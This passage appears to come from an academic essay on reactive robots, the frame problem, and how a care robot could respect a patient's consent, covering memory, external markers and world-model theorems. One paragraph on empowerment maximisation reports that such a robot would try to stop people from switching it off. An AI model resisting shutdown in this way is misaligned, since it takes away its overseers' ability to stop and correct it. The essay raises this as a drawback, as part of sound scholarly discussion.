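The philosopher Erik Rietveld, in *Context-switching and responsiveness to real relevance*, doubts that the two problems can be separated. Whether the song is relevant to the female cricket depends on her whole situation, and she should not follow it if she is starving or a predator has arrived. Rietveld compares special-purpose mechanisms to utilization behaviour, a condition that can follow frontal lobe damage, in which people use familiar objects on sight, whether or not it is appropriate. One may start to undress on seeing a bed in someone else's house, and another may eat the examiner's apple during a test. They do these things competently and are not distressed afterwards. Herbert was in a similar position, because it could not tell an abandoned can from one that someone was saving.

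Wheeler could reply that the ownership of the bed is part of the context. Rietveld asks where this would stop, because it also matters whether the person is tired and whether the building is on fire. A context that included all such facts would be the whole situation, which no special-purpose mechanism covers. A designer could add a layer that suppresses the cricket's response to the song when a predator is near, and subsumption makes such additions fairly easy. But each layer settles only a conflict the designer foresaw.

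### How many reactions would the designer have to foresee?

In 1987, the computer scientist Marcel Schoppers proposed giving robots "universal plans", which assign an action to every situation a robot might meet. The robot only has to read its sensors and look up the action. With n yes-or-no sensors, a complete table of reactions has 2ⁿ entries. Ten sensors require 1,024 entries, and a hundred require about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A designer who could fill in a billion entries per second would need about 40 trillion years to finish the larger table.

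A circuit of logic gates might store the same information more compactly. In 1989, Matthew Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, used a counting argument to show that it usually cannot. Suppose that there is only one possible action, so that the plan just determines whether the robot acts. There are 2ⁿ situations and two choices for each, which makes 2^(2ⁿ) different plans. Now suppose that the designer has g gates with two inputs each. There are 16 types of gate, and each input can come from any of the n sensors or g gates, as can the final output. The number of possible circuits is therefore at most

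16ᵍ × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

With ten sensors and 50 gates, this comes to about 2⁷⁹⁷ circuits. But there are 2¹⁰²⁴ plans, more than 10⁶⁸ times as many, so nearly all plans need more than 50 gates. With a hundred sensors, most plans need at least about 7 × 10²⁷ gates by the same calculation. Ginsberg concluded that a robot in an uncertain world has to think before it acts.

The argument is valid, but it concerns typical plans, in which the right action in one situation gives no clue to the right action in the next. Real tasks have structure that a small circuit can exploit. Ginsberg's example of a task that would defeat universal plans was stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake". Chapman replied with Blockhead, the block-copying program, which does this efficiently with a 152-gate decision circuit.

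Suppose the soda-can robot has a hundred yes-or-no sensors. One detects red straight ahead, and another detects anything within 30 centimetres. A single AND gate connected to those two sensors can replace the whole table, because it gives the correct output for all 1.3 × 10³⁰ entries. One gate is enough because someone has already judged the other 98 sensors irrelevant.

Ginsberg noticed the same thing in a solution to the fruitcake problem by Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher. Nilsson had assumed special sensors that detected how much of the word was already in place and which block to move first, so Ginsberg found it hardly surprising that the plan was simple. Chapman likewise had to work out where Blockhead should put its visual markers. Chapman is right that a reactive system need not be impossibly large, but this doesn't show that the system can find the structure that keeps it small.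 A person found that structure in these examples, though natural selection or a learning program might also be able to find it.

Ginsberg's best example is also a moral one. Schoppers had imagined a baby who wanders around knocking over the robot's blocks. Ginsberg asks what a person would do if the baby kept moving the first block while they fetched the second. They might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom. Ginsberg adds that it would also matter whose baby it was, since people can discipline their own children more effectively than other people's. They also have more right to discipline their own, and a baby alone in a bathroom may come to harm. A circuit built for stacking blocks would have no input for whose baby it was or whether the baby was safe.

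Planning before acting does not guarantee a better result, because a planner can consider whose baby it is only if its description of the room includes parents. Ginsberg accepts that a designer can prepare a robot for all the reasonably likely events. But a robot that cannot replan when something unexpected happens remains "permanently limited by design decisions".

### Does the robot's behaviour come from its designer?

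Brooks would have resisted the idea that the designer decides everything. He said that intelligent behaviour emerges from simple behaviours as they interact with one another and with the world. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, is sceptical, pointing out that Allen's makers designed the way it avoided things. Nobody programmed the exact path Allen took across a room, but the makers of such robots keep adjusting them until they behave as desired.

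Müller argues that Brooks gave up central control, not representation. His example is the Weather Rock, which hangs from a tree at a club in Australia. A sign beside it says that if the rock is wet, it is raining, and if it is swinging, it is windy. The rock carries information about the weather, but it represents the weather only for people who use it that way. Müller thinks the same is true of the symbols in an ordinary AI program. Briggs's M1 recorded that the red tower belonged to someone else, but on this view the record was about ownership only for the programmer. The same applies to the signal from the halting layer's camera. If Brooks's robots contain no representations, neither do traditional robots, which differ in having a central program that makes the decisions.

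This standard is demanding, since some philosophers hold that an internal state can represent something just by having that function, and Müller leaves the dispute open. But his view about control has a practical consequence either way. He cites a standard AI textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report that subsumption robots are hard to adapt to new tasks and hard to understand once many simple machines interact. Commercial robots therefore tend to use reactive control only in their lowest layer. Arkin's governor kept its prohibitions in a list, which a military lawyer could read and dispute. In a subsumption robot, the priority of a patient's safety over her privacy might consist only in which wire suppresses which. The designer would still have made a moral decision, but other people would find it harder to identify and challenge.

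### A robot with nothing at stake

Some critics think that a robot could have its own sense of relevance only if something mattered to it. They are enactivists, cognitive scientists who hold that living things give their surroundings meaning through their efforts to stay alive. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied this idea to robots in 2009. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, explain their criticism by dividing the frame problem into two parts. A robot that keeps sensing the world can keep up with what has changed, but it can't determine for itself which changes matter, even if a designer gives it goals.

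Froese and Ziemke set two requirements for things to matter to an agent itself, and *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) adopts and develops them. The first is autonomy, in the sense that the processes that make up the agent must keep one another going, and the agent falls apart if they stop. The second is adaptivity: the agent adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings to avoid whatever would destroy it. A bacterium meets both requirements. It swims towards food and away from toxins, and food is good for the bacterium itself, whatever an observer may think. A robot vacuum cleaner also heads for its charger when its battery is low, but it does not need the charge to stay in one piece, and it can spend months in a cupboard and start again when somebody plugs it in.

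Kiverstein and his co-authors acknowledge that engineers have found it difficult to build a machine that maintains itself as a bacterium does. Some researchers have tried instead to build robots whose habits of sensing and moving sustain themselves. Guckelsberger and Salge propose giving the robot an aim that depends only on its relation to its surroundings. They call it empowerment, and it measures how much the robot's next action could affect what it senses afterwards:

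Empowerment = max I(S;A)

Here A is the action, S is the sensor reading that follows, and I(S;A) is the information, in bits, that each gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions. Suppose a robot can try to move north, south, east or west, and always senses its exact position. In an open room, the four actions have four different results, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. At the end of a narrow corridor, three of the actions leave it where it is and one moves it back, so only two results are possible and its empowerment is 1 bit. If someone switches it off, its empowerment is zero. A robot that maintained its empowerment would therefore avoid dead ends without a rule about corridors, but Guckelsberger and Salge point out that it would also try to stop people from switching it off.

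That drawback suggests a wider difficulty with using enactivism in machine ethics. A robot with needs of its own would have reasons to notice whatever affected them. It might discover for itself that electrical sockets matter, but its needs would not lead it to discover that Edith's privacy matters. Dreyfus concluded that a machine could learn what is significant to people only if it had a model of a body very like ours, with our desires, pleasures, pains and cultural background. He thought nobody would ever build one.

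But a machine doesn't need interests of its own to protect someone else's. A smoke alarm has nothing at stake in a fire, and it still wakes people up. The enactivists are right that its makers decided what is relevant, but this is a problem only when they overlooked something that matters.

### When can a designer decide in advance?

A designer who fixes a robot's triggers decides in advance what will count morally, which makes the robot what Moor calls an implicit ethical agent. This can be entirely acceptable. Some table saws stop the blade within milliseconds when it touches skin. The designer knew what the saw would be doing and what could go wrong. Contact with skin matters in the same way every time, and stopping is always the right response, so the saw doesn't need to deliberate. A false alarm ruins a blade, but that is much less serious than losing a finger.

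The saw works in what Wheeler would call an essentially closed world, one with few contexts, in which a designer can identify everything that might be relevant. A home is not like this. Suppose the designer of Edith's robot adds a layer that keeps it out of her bedroom whenever the door is shut. On most days this protects her privacy, but if she has fallen in the bedroom, it stops the robot from helping her. The designer could add a microphone and a second layer that sends the robot in when it detects a cry for help. The robot would then also intrude whenever someone cried for help in a film she was watching.

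The designer might eventually reach a good compromise, but people's preferences differ. Some would rather risk lying on the floor for an hour than have a robot come in while they are undressed, and others would choose the opposite. Edith is entitled to make that choice herself, and to make it differently when she is ill. With fixed triggers, the designer makes it for everyone who buys the robot. Fixed triggers are therefore a poor basis for moral decisions when a trigger's significance varies or the people affected may reasonably disagree about it, unless someone is available to intervene.

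A closed setting can also become an open one. A robot that carries linen along a staff corridor at night may only need to stop when something is in its way. If the hospital later sends it through a children's ward during visiting hours, the robot will have the same triggers but meet people and situations that its designer never considered. The robot cannot detect this change, so the hospital has to treat the new route as a new moral decision.

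## Which moral facts can a robot not read off its sensors?

A purely reactive robot acts only on what it senses now, so a designer may know exactly what matters in Edith's house and still be unable to build one that responds to it. If she withdrew a permission at breakfast, nothing in the kitchen at noon may show it. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) raised a general form of this worry in reply to Brooks. Kirsh read Brooks as proposing that perhaps 97 percent of human activity needs no concepts, only the kind of control we share with insects, and tried to find the limits of such control.

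### What the situation can settle

Kirsh concedes a good deal to Brooks. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle can see whether a piece fits a gap. A correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player need not think ahead. If five pieces look plausible, the player can try one, and the way it jams shows which corner to look at. Similarly, a robot might recognize every door in a building by a pair of opposite corners, as long as the robot stays upright and nobody installs a different kind of door.

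On this account, control by the situation works if the agent can perceive enough cues from where it stands and the actions they prompt have no irreversibly bad results later. Some moral behaviour meets both conditions. For example, a robot carrying hot soup can slow down whenever a child is near, and slowing down does little harm. But Brooks's approach tolerates a bad move because the robot can usually carry on from its new position or go back, and a robot that reads out Edith's diagnosis in front of a visitor can't undo the disclosure.

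Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that the situation alone does not settle:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one often has to predict
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, as in taking precautions against a future danger
- understanding a situation from a standpoint other than one's own, as in following a recipe or taking advice
- solving problems, such as working out how much paper a parcel needs
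- creative activities, such as conversation, music and mime

A care robot would do most of these every day. When it makes tea for visitors, the number of cups depends on how many people are sitting in another room. Advice is harder to handle, because it can change the meaning of what the robot senses afterwards. Suppose a nurse mentions that Edith has lost the feeling in her feet. The robot can no longer take Edith's calm expression as evidence that the bath water is safe, although she looks just as she did the day before.

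Kirsh thinks such activities require concepts. By his definition, someone who has a concept can recognize what several things have in common across different contexts, consider that other things might share it, and combine it freely with other concepts, including in thoughts about what is not the case. Someone with the concept of red understands that apples and paint can both be red. The soda-can robot's halting layer detects red, but it can't consider what would follow if somebody painted the green tower red.

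Kirsh's moral example is a child who doesn't hit a dog because it would hurt the dog. The child can't tell from a sleeping dog's appearance that it can feel pain, but infers this from the fact that dogs are alive. The psychologist J. J. Gibson argued that people perceive such properties directly, just as they perceive that a postbox is for posting letters. Kirsh replies that this can't be true of every property that bears on action, though he doesn't say which properties it is true of. An engineer could bypass the inference by connecting a dog detector to the circuit that stops the robot's arm, but this wouldn't protect other animals, such as hedgehogs.

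Kirsh argues from examples rather than experiments. Brooks's side held that most actions happen too quickly for a creature to retrieve organized memories and reason with them. Kirsh admits that nobody can settle this without knowing how fast a given creature's memory is. But he points out that people choose among dozens of words within a fraction of a second when they speak, so using concepts need not be slow.

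### What is absent, possible or abstract

In 1994, the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called such problems "representation-hungry". A problem is representation-hungry if it concerns something absent, non-existent or merely possible, or a property whose physical signs are too varied and irregular for a simple detector. As Facchin reconstructs their argument in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, Clark and Toribio accepted that some robots manage without internal representations, but objected that these robots faced only tasks in which their surroundings supplied a usable signal.

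In one of their examples, a macaque that grooms a high-ranking female can expect her support in a fight, so other macaques would be wise not to fight a monkey they have seen grooming her. They often do avoid such fights, long after the grooming has stopped. Facchin gives belonging to the pope as an example of a property with varied signs. The pope's ring, robes and staff look nothing alike, and nothing in their appearance shows whose they are.

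Many moral facts concern the past, things out of sensor range, or events that are merely possible, so a robot can't read them off its sensors. If the robot has promised to wake Edith at three, it can't detect the promise by looking at her, because she would look the same asleep if it had promised nothing. When it is about to lock the back door for the night, it can't detect that her brother is in the garden shed. It also can't see the fall that a rucked-up rug might cause, even if it can see the rug.

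Thefts have no physical feature in common. A thief may pick up a purse, drive away in a car, type a number into a bank's website or simply fail to return a book. Each of these may look exactly like the same act done lawfully with the owner's permission, so a detector that recognized all four would still flag many innocent people.

Clark and Toribio claimed only that nobody had yet shown how to solve such problems without internal representations, not that it couldn't be done. In *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, Degenaar and Myin object that a thing's absence is not by itself a reason to suppose that representations are involved. They imagine a woman who has to walk round a sideboard in her hallway. If someone removes it, she may keep walking the same curve out of habit, perhaps without noticing that it has gone. The same process guides her before and after, so if it involved no representation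 before, removing the sideboard does not create one.

This is a good objection to an argument about what minds contain, but Edith's problem doesn't depend on what we call the robot's internal states. For the robot to respect her wishes, something that affects its motors has to differ depending on whether she has withdrawn her consent.

### The price of an identical scene

Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, studied perceptual aliasing in programs that, like Pengi, track only a few objects at a time and can't tell apart situations that differ only in what they aren't tracking. They built a program that learned where to look as well as what to do, and demonstrated it on a simple task with blocks. This works because the relevant difference is somewhere the program can look. Edith's robot could point its camera at every corner of the kitchen and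 still not find out what she said at breakfast. *Perseus* (2011), a paper on planning under uncertainty, states the usual conclusion that an agent needs some form of memory when its observations do not identify the situation.

A short calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose that Edith is about to do her exercises, and that there is a probability q that she has withdrawn her consent to filming. The scene is the same either way, so a memoryless policy has to film with the same probability p in both cases. It makes a mistake if it films after she has withdrawn, which has probability qp, or if it doesn't film although she still consents and wants the recording, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − p). In total:

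Error = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

This is a weighted average of q and 1 − q, with weights p and 1 − p, so no choice of p can bring it below the smaller of the two. If q = 0.5, the error is 0.5 whatever the robot does. If q = 0.1, the error is 0.9 − 0.8p, which is lowest when p = 1, so the best policy is to film every time. That policy is wrong one time in ten, and every mistake violates Edith's refusal. Filming nine times in ten, to match the odds, would raise the error to 0.18. A sharper camera would not reduce the error, because the scene contains no further visible evidence of whether Edith has refused.

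The calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad, which they aren't. Suppose that filming Edith against her will is 20 times as bad as missing a session. Then always filming has an expected harm of 20 × 0.1 = 2, and never filming has an expected harm of 0.9, so the robot should never film. It no longer violates her privacy, but nine times in ten it fails to do something she wants. Changing the weights only changes which mistake the robot makes.

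Randomized strategies can simulate memory "to a certain extent", according to *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018). For example, a cleaning robot may have to turn left to leave one corner and right to leave another, but be unable to tell the two apart. A fixed rule will trap it in one of them, but choosing a direction at random will eventually get it out of either. This works because a wrong turn only wastes time. A robot that has filmed Edith against her will can't undo it by trying again, and the formula shows that choosing at random between filming and not filming never beats the better option.

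Suppose the robot stores a bit b, which it sets to 1 when Edith withdraws her consent and back to 0 when she gives it again, and films only if b = 0. If b is always correct, the error is zero for every value of q. If b is wrong with probability e, the error is e. With q = 0.1, a robot that always films is wrong one time in ten, so a robot whose bit is wrong one time in 20 makes half as many mistakes. If the bit is wrong more than one time in ten, the robot would do better to ignore it and always film, at least if filming without consent and failing to film with consent count equally.

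The calculation shows that memoryless policies fail, but it does not refute Brooks's whole approach, because he allowed his robots to have state. Herbert, which retained no information for longer than three seconds, could not have kept respecting a refusal made at breakfast, but a subsumption robot with one more register could, by storing the refusal as a bit. That robot would face a small part of the logical frame problem, because the bit has to persist until Edith says something that changes it. A successor-state axiom like the one for her permissions would ensure this, and so would a simple electronic latch. Although the bit is easy to store, recognizing a withdrawal in what Edith says remains as hard as before.

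### Can the world remember for the robot?

A defender of memoryless robots can reply that the bit could be stored outside the robot. Edith could put on a red wristband whenever she doesn't want anyone to film her. The two situations would then look different, and a robot that never filmed anyone with a red wristband would need no memory.

People use such devices all the time. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, mention tying a string around a finger and leaving a book by the door to remember to take it to work. One of their test problems is a cart that shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point and can't sense whether it is loaded. Halfway along the track, its sensors read the same in both directions, so without memory it can't tell which way to go. The cart can solve this with an external bit, which it sets at the unloading point and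 clears at the loading point. It drives right while the bit is set and left while it is clear.

*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) points out that a policy with a finite memory can be modelled as a memoryless one with an external memory. Where the bit is stored makes no mathematical difference, but it matters in Edith's house because it affects who can see the bit, who can change it and who has to remember to do so.

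Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, work out when the environment can serve as an agent's memory. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees a different observation occurred earlier. In their example, Alice folds the corner of a page to mark her place in a book, so a folded corner guarantees that she has already seen the page unfolded. They prove that any history containing an artifact can be shortened by at least one observation without losing information about what the agent will observe next.

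They also ran simulations in which agents learned to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. An agent that had 16 adjustable numbers per action and could see the shortest path earned more reward than one that had 64 but saw no path. The experimenters drew that path, so it was more like a signpost than a memory. However, they report a similar benefit when the agent left its own trail as it moved.

By the definition, a red wristband is an artifact of a refusal if nobody ever wears one without having refused. This rules out false alarms, but protecting Edith requires the converse, that she never refuses without putting the wristband on. If she says no and leaves it in the drawer, the robot sees the same bare wrist as on a day when she consents. The calculation then applies again to bare-wrist days, with q as the probability of an unmarked refusal.

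It would be safer to reverse the convention, so that the robot films only if Edith is wearing a green wristband. If she forgets to put it on, the robot just misses a session. But the robot can't tell from a green wristband at noon whether she still agrees to be filmed. If she changes her mind during the exercises, she has to take it off, and she may be too upset to think of it. Her brother could also put it on her because he wants the video. The convention relies on Edith to make sure the wristband reflects her wishes, which is hard for a patient who is confused or in pain, and such patients are likely to have care robots.

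A locked door works differently, because the robot doesn't have to learn anything from it. If Edith locks her bedroom, the robot stays out even if it has no record of her wishes or its camera is broken. But the lock prevents only acts that require getting through the door, and it prevents them even in an emergency.

A sign on the wall can give more information than a wristband, but the robot has to read it and apply it. Facchin relies heavily on signs in his reply to Clark and Toribio. He says their argument rests on the false assumption that our surroundings generally lack information about absent things. In his example, Benedetta lands at an airport some 60 kilometres from Milan's cathedral, which she has never visited. She finds her way to the cathedral using station signs and a metro map, and could also have asked someone.

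Facchin is right about Milan, where transport companies put up and maintain the signs. But there is usually no sign to tell a robot that something was promised or stolen. Facchin also leaves open how Benedetta knows to follow the metro sign rather than the toilet sign, since he is not trying to explain how her mind works. A robot's designer has to answer that question, because it is the relevance problem again.

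Asking is often better than relying on a marker. If the robot asks Edith whether it may film, her answer lets it tell the two situations apart, and nobody has to maintain a marker between sessions. But she has to be awake and able to answer, and the robot needs a reason to ask. It also can't ask the owner of a borrowed radio if the owner has gone abroad.

### Remembering and foreseeing

A stored bit records something that has happened. A predictive model takes a situation and a possible action and returns the likely result. The robot that checks its bit before filming needs no idea of what filming would do to Edith. Moral tasks differ in which of these they require:

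| Task for Edith's robot | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Stop its arm when it touches her | Current sensing |
| Refrain from filming after a refusal | A stored bit, or a marker that someone keeps accurate |
| Leave her brother's beer in the fridge | A record of who owns what, or labels |
| Report a missed dose after the deadline | A stored record and a clock |
| Decide whether mopping now could make her slip later | A prediction of when the floor will dry and where she will walk |
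| Decide whether to tell her tonight that her sister is ill | A prediction of how she will take the news |

A designer can sometimes make the prediction in advance and build in the result. To follow a rule against mopping in the hour before Edith's nap ends, the robot needs only a clock, but the rule fails if she starts getting up early. Kirsh accepts that linked finite-state machines might handle future events that depend in a simple way on what the robot can perceive now. If a pan handle sticks out over the edge of the cooker, the robot can turn it inwards without representing a scald.

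He expects such machines to become unreliable when the present could lead to many futures that call for opposite actions. Suppose Edith asks for her sleeping tablet two hours early. If she takes it and sleeps until morning, it does no harm. If she takes it and gets up in the night while still drowsy, she may fall. If the robot refuses, she may lie awake worrying. The robot has to compare these outcomes and perhaps arrange something else, such as leaving a light on. To do this, it needs some way of predicting them, whether or not a designer gave it an explicit world model.

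A robot also needs a way to weigh things that are not in front of it. Kirsh objects to what he calls the refrigerator model of desire, in which a creature opens the door and picks whatever it most wants at that moment from what is inside. He would pass up a nasty breakfast for a voucher for a five-course lunch, even though the lunch is not yet there to choose. A care robot with a fixed rule that rest comes before company might send Edith's grandson away because she looks tired, although she would gladly lose an afternoon's sleep to see him before he goes abroad.

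Some duties require both memory and foresight. To wake Edith at three, the robot needs a clock and a record of its promise. But if it starts a 40-minute battery charge at 2:40 and can't leave the charger until the battery is full, it will break the promise even though it still has the record. To avoid this, it has to check the record before it starts charging and know how long charging takes.

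## Can a capable agent really do without a world model?

A robot needs some way to predict what will happen if Edith takes her sleeping tablet early, but this need not be an explicit world model. A robot that learned by trial and error might instead have an implicit model, which is information about how the world works that no designer put there but that someone could recover from the robot's behaviour or internal states. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) points out that Brooks's case against explicit representations leaves open whether successful robots rely on implicit ones.

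The term "world model" is loose. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use it for learned simulators, video generators and several other things, and a model only needs to capture what its purpose requires. Some of the theorems below count almost anything as a model.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a regulator whose action, together with the state of the system it regulates, determines an outcome. They call the regulator optimal if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy.

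Suppose a robot runs Edith's bath. When the water is cold, the robot sometimes opens the hot tap, which brings the bath to 38 °C, and sometimes does nothing, which leaves it at 30 °C. The robot could make the outcomes less varied by shifting towards whichever result is more common. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes actions that lead to different results in the same state. If two actions lead to the same result, it can drop one of them without changing the result. The simplest optimal regulator is a rule that assigns one action to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call such a rule a model of the system.

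This is much weaker than the title suggests. A reactive robot already has a rule that assigns an action to each state, so the soda-can robot's halting layer could count as a model of the tower in front of it. The rule may even assign the same action to every state, and then it contains no information about the system. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, though they consider these unnecessarily complex. And low entropy means only that the outcomes are consistent, so a robot that ran every bath at a scalding 60 °C would get a perfect score.

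John Wentworth repaired the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). His regulator maximizes expected utility instead of minimizing entropy, and it has incomplete information about the system. The most important change is that it receives its goal only after it has stored what it observed. Suppose the robot looks round the kitchen at breakfast and gets its instructions at noon. If the only possible instruction is to make sure the cooker is off, one stored bit is enough. If it might also have to find Edith's glasses or count the clean cups, it has to store more. When the possible goals are varied enough, it must store the probability of every possible state of the kitchen, given what it saw, which is a model in a more familiar sense.

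### A copy of the disturbance

In control theory, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more precise result for linear systems in 1976, called the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarizes it, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must, under suitable conditions, contain a copy of the process that generates them.

For example, a robot is pushing Edith's wheelchair at 1 metre per second when it reaches a steady slope that would slow the chair by 0.5 metres per second. If the robot adds 4 units of push for every metre per second of lost speed, and each unit adds 1 metre per second, the chair settles at 0.9 metres per second. The loss of 0.1 produces 0.4 units of extra push, which offsets all but 0.1 of the slope's effect. A stronger response would shrink this error but never remove it, because the robot adds no extra push when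 there is no error.

The remedy is to add a running total of the error to the push. The total grows while the chair is too slow and stops at 0.5, which is exactly the slope's effect. The effect of a steady slope is constant, and the running total also stays constant once the error is zero. On a ferry that rocks regularly, the controller would need an oscillator with the same period as the rocking.

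The stored number is information about the slope, but the robot can't use it to work out that the chair will roll backwards if it lets go. Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that both the internal model principle and the good regulator theorem define "internal model" so loosely that the term covers systems that don't use one. Neither result is a serious problem for Brooks, whose robots could easily store a running total.

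### Agents that cope with changes

Recent theorems use a stricter standard. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that continues to make good decisions when its environment changes must have learned a causal model of it, regardless of its training or architecture. They make several assumptions about the changes and the agent:

- Each change is an intervention on the variables in the environment, such as fixing the value of one or shifting it, or a random mixture of such interventions.
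- The agent knows which change has taken place and can adjust its decisions.
- It does nearly as well as possible after every change of this kind, including unlikely ones.
- The changes matter, in that no single way of deciding is best in all the resulting environments.
- The agent's decision affects how well things turn out, but does not alter the environmental variables that also matter.

Suppose Edith usually closes her curtains when she has a migraine, and the robot has to decide whether to vacuum. It can learn from experience to keep quiet when the curtains are closed. One day her brother closes them to keep out the sun, and the robot knows this. If migraines lead to closed curtains, the curtains are no longer evidence of a migraine, but if closed curtains somehow caused migraines, the robot should still keep quiet. Both hypotheses fit the robot's earlier experience, but the right decision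 now depends on which is true. A robot that decides well after every such change must have the direction of causation right, and an observer could work out that direction from its decisions.

No real robot does well after every possible intervention. The theorem also has an approximate version, in which an agent whose decisions are slightly worse than optimal must have an approximately correct model.

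### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal instead. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. The theorem applies to an agent that, for every goal up to depth n, succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If δ is 0.1 and a perfect agent would achieve some goal 80 percent of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72 percent of the time. Anyone who can observe how such an agent chooses can then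 estimate each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P̂ is the estimate.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Imagine a sticking door that opens on 80 percent of pushes. The robot may press a green button and then push the door ten times, succeeding if it opens at most k times. Or it may press a red button and push the door ten times, succeeding if it opens more than k times. After each push it returns to the closed door. It can't influence how often the door opens, so all that matters is which button it presses first. The observer repeats the offer with different values of k:

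| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | Red |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | Red |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | Green |

A perfect agent switches to green at k = 8, so the observer estimates the probability as 8/10, or 0.8. An imperfect agent may press the wrong button when the two chances are close. But at k = 7 and k = 8 the worse button has at most about 60 percent of the better one's chance, so an agent with a δ of 0.3 would have to switch at the same point. The observer gets this estimate without looking inside the agent or watching it push the door.

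Ten attempts don't fix the probability exactly, since a perfect agent would also switch at 8 if the door opened on 78 percent of pushes. More attempts give a finer estimate. Fifty attempts make a goal of depth 101, because each attempt involves two subgoals and pressing the button is another. With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most

√( 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (100 × 0.9) ) ≈ 0.06

The estimate therefore lies between 0.74 and 0.86. An agent that can handle goals about a hundred times as deep must have information that is roughly ten times as accurate.

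These probabilities cover what actions leave unchanged as well as what they change. They determine, for instance, how likely a blue object is to stay blue when the robot carries it into the garden. An agent that meets the theorem's standard therefore has the information that a designer would otherwise write down as frame axioms. But the agent still has to learn this information, and the theorem takes the list of possible states as given. If that list doesn't distinguish a state in which Edith consents from one in which she doesn't, the agent won't learn the difference, however competent it is.

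Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 with the least experience to 0.034 with the most, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. But each agent had built a model from its experience and planned with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, not that it can find one in an agent built without one.

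### Why classical reactive robots are exempt

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal must be achieved right after the first action, an observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from even a perfect agent. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. If pushing and pulling a door are equally likely to open it, an agent that always pushes is perfect whether that probability is 1 percent or 99 percent.

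Most behaviours in classical reactive robots are of this kind. The halting layer has to prevent a collision in the next moment, and it can do this by stopping as long as stopping is safer than driving on. Allen's avoid layer likewise turns the latest echoes into a movement without predicting where the movement will lead.

Herbert, the can-collecting robot, is a less obvious case, because fetching a can and bringing it home took many steps. But its designer made each step follow from what Herbert could sense at the time. Nobody could give it a different job, so the theorem, which is about agents that can take on many goals, does not apply to it. By contrast, Toto, the robot from Brooks's group that could travel to different landmarks on request, had a map.

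Harwood and colleagues calculate how much information about the environment a policy contains if it is optimal for a single fixed goal. With n states, m actions and no prior information favouring one environment over another, it contains exactly n log₂ m bits. For 16 states and 4 actions, that is 32 bits, just enough to list one action for each state. A full model of the same environment contains 16 × 4 × 15 = 960 independent probabilities. A robot with one job can therefore do it perfectly with very little information about the world, which is much what Brooks found in practice.

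### A network that learned to plan

"Model-free" training means rewarding an agent for success without giving it a model or training it to predict what its actions will do. An agent trained this way is not necessarily reactive. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network trained this way to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into the wrong corner stays there, and planning ahead helps.

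They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read planning concepts from the network's internal activity. For each square on the board, a probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. They then examined how these plans formed as the network computed.

A probe can find information that the network does not use. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the network's internal activity to encode a different plan, and its behaviour changed accordingly. They also found that the plans emerged in training at about the time the network began to benefit from extra computation. The network's method resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the target squares at the same time.

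This is good evidence that planning can develop without a designer's help, though it comes from one type of network in a game with simple, fixed rules. The network also carried information from one move to the next, so it was not a memoryless policy. A robot whose designer calls it model-free may therefore be doing much of what Brooks's robots avoided.

### Replies and extensions

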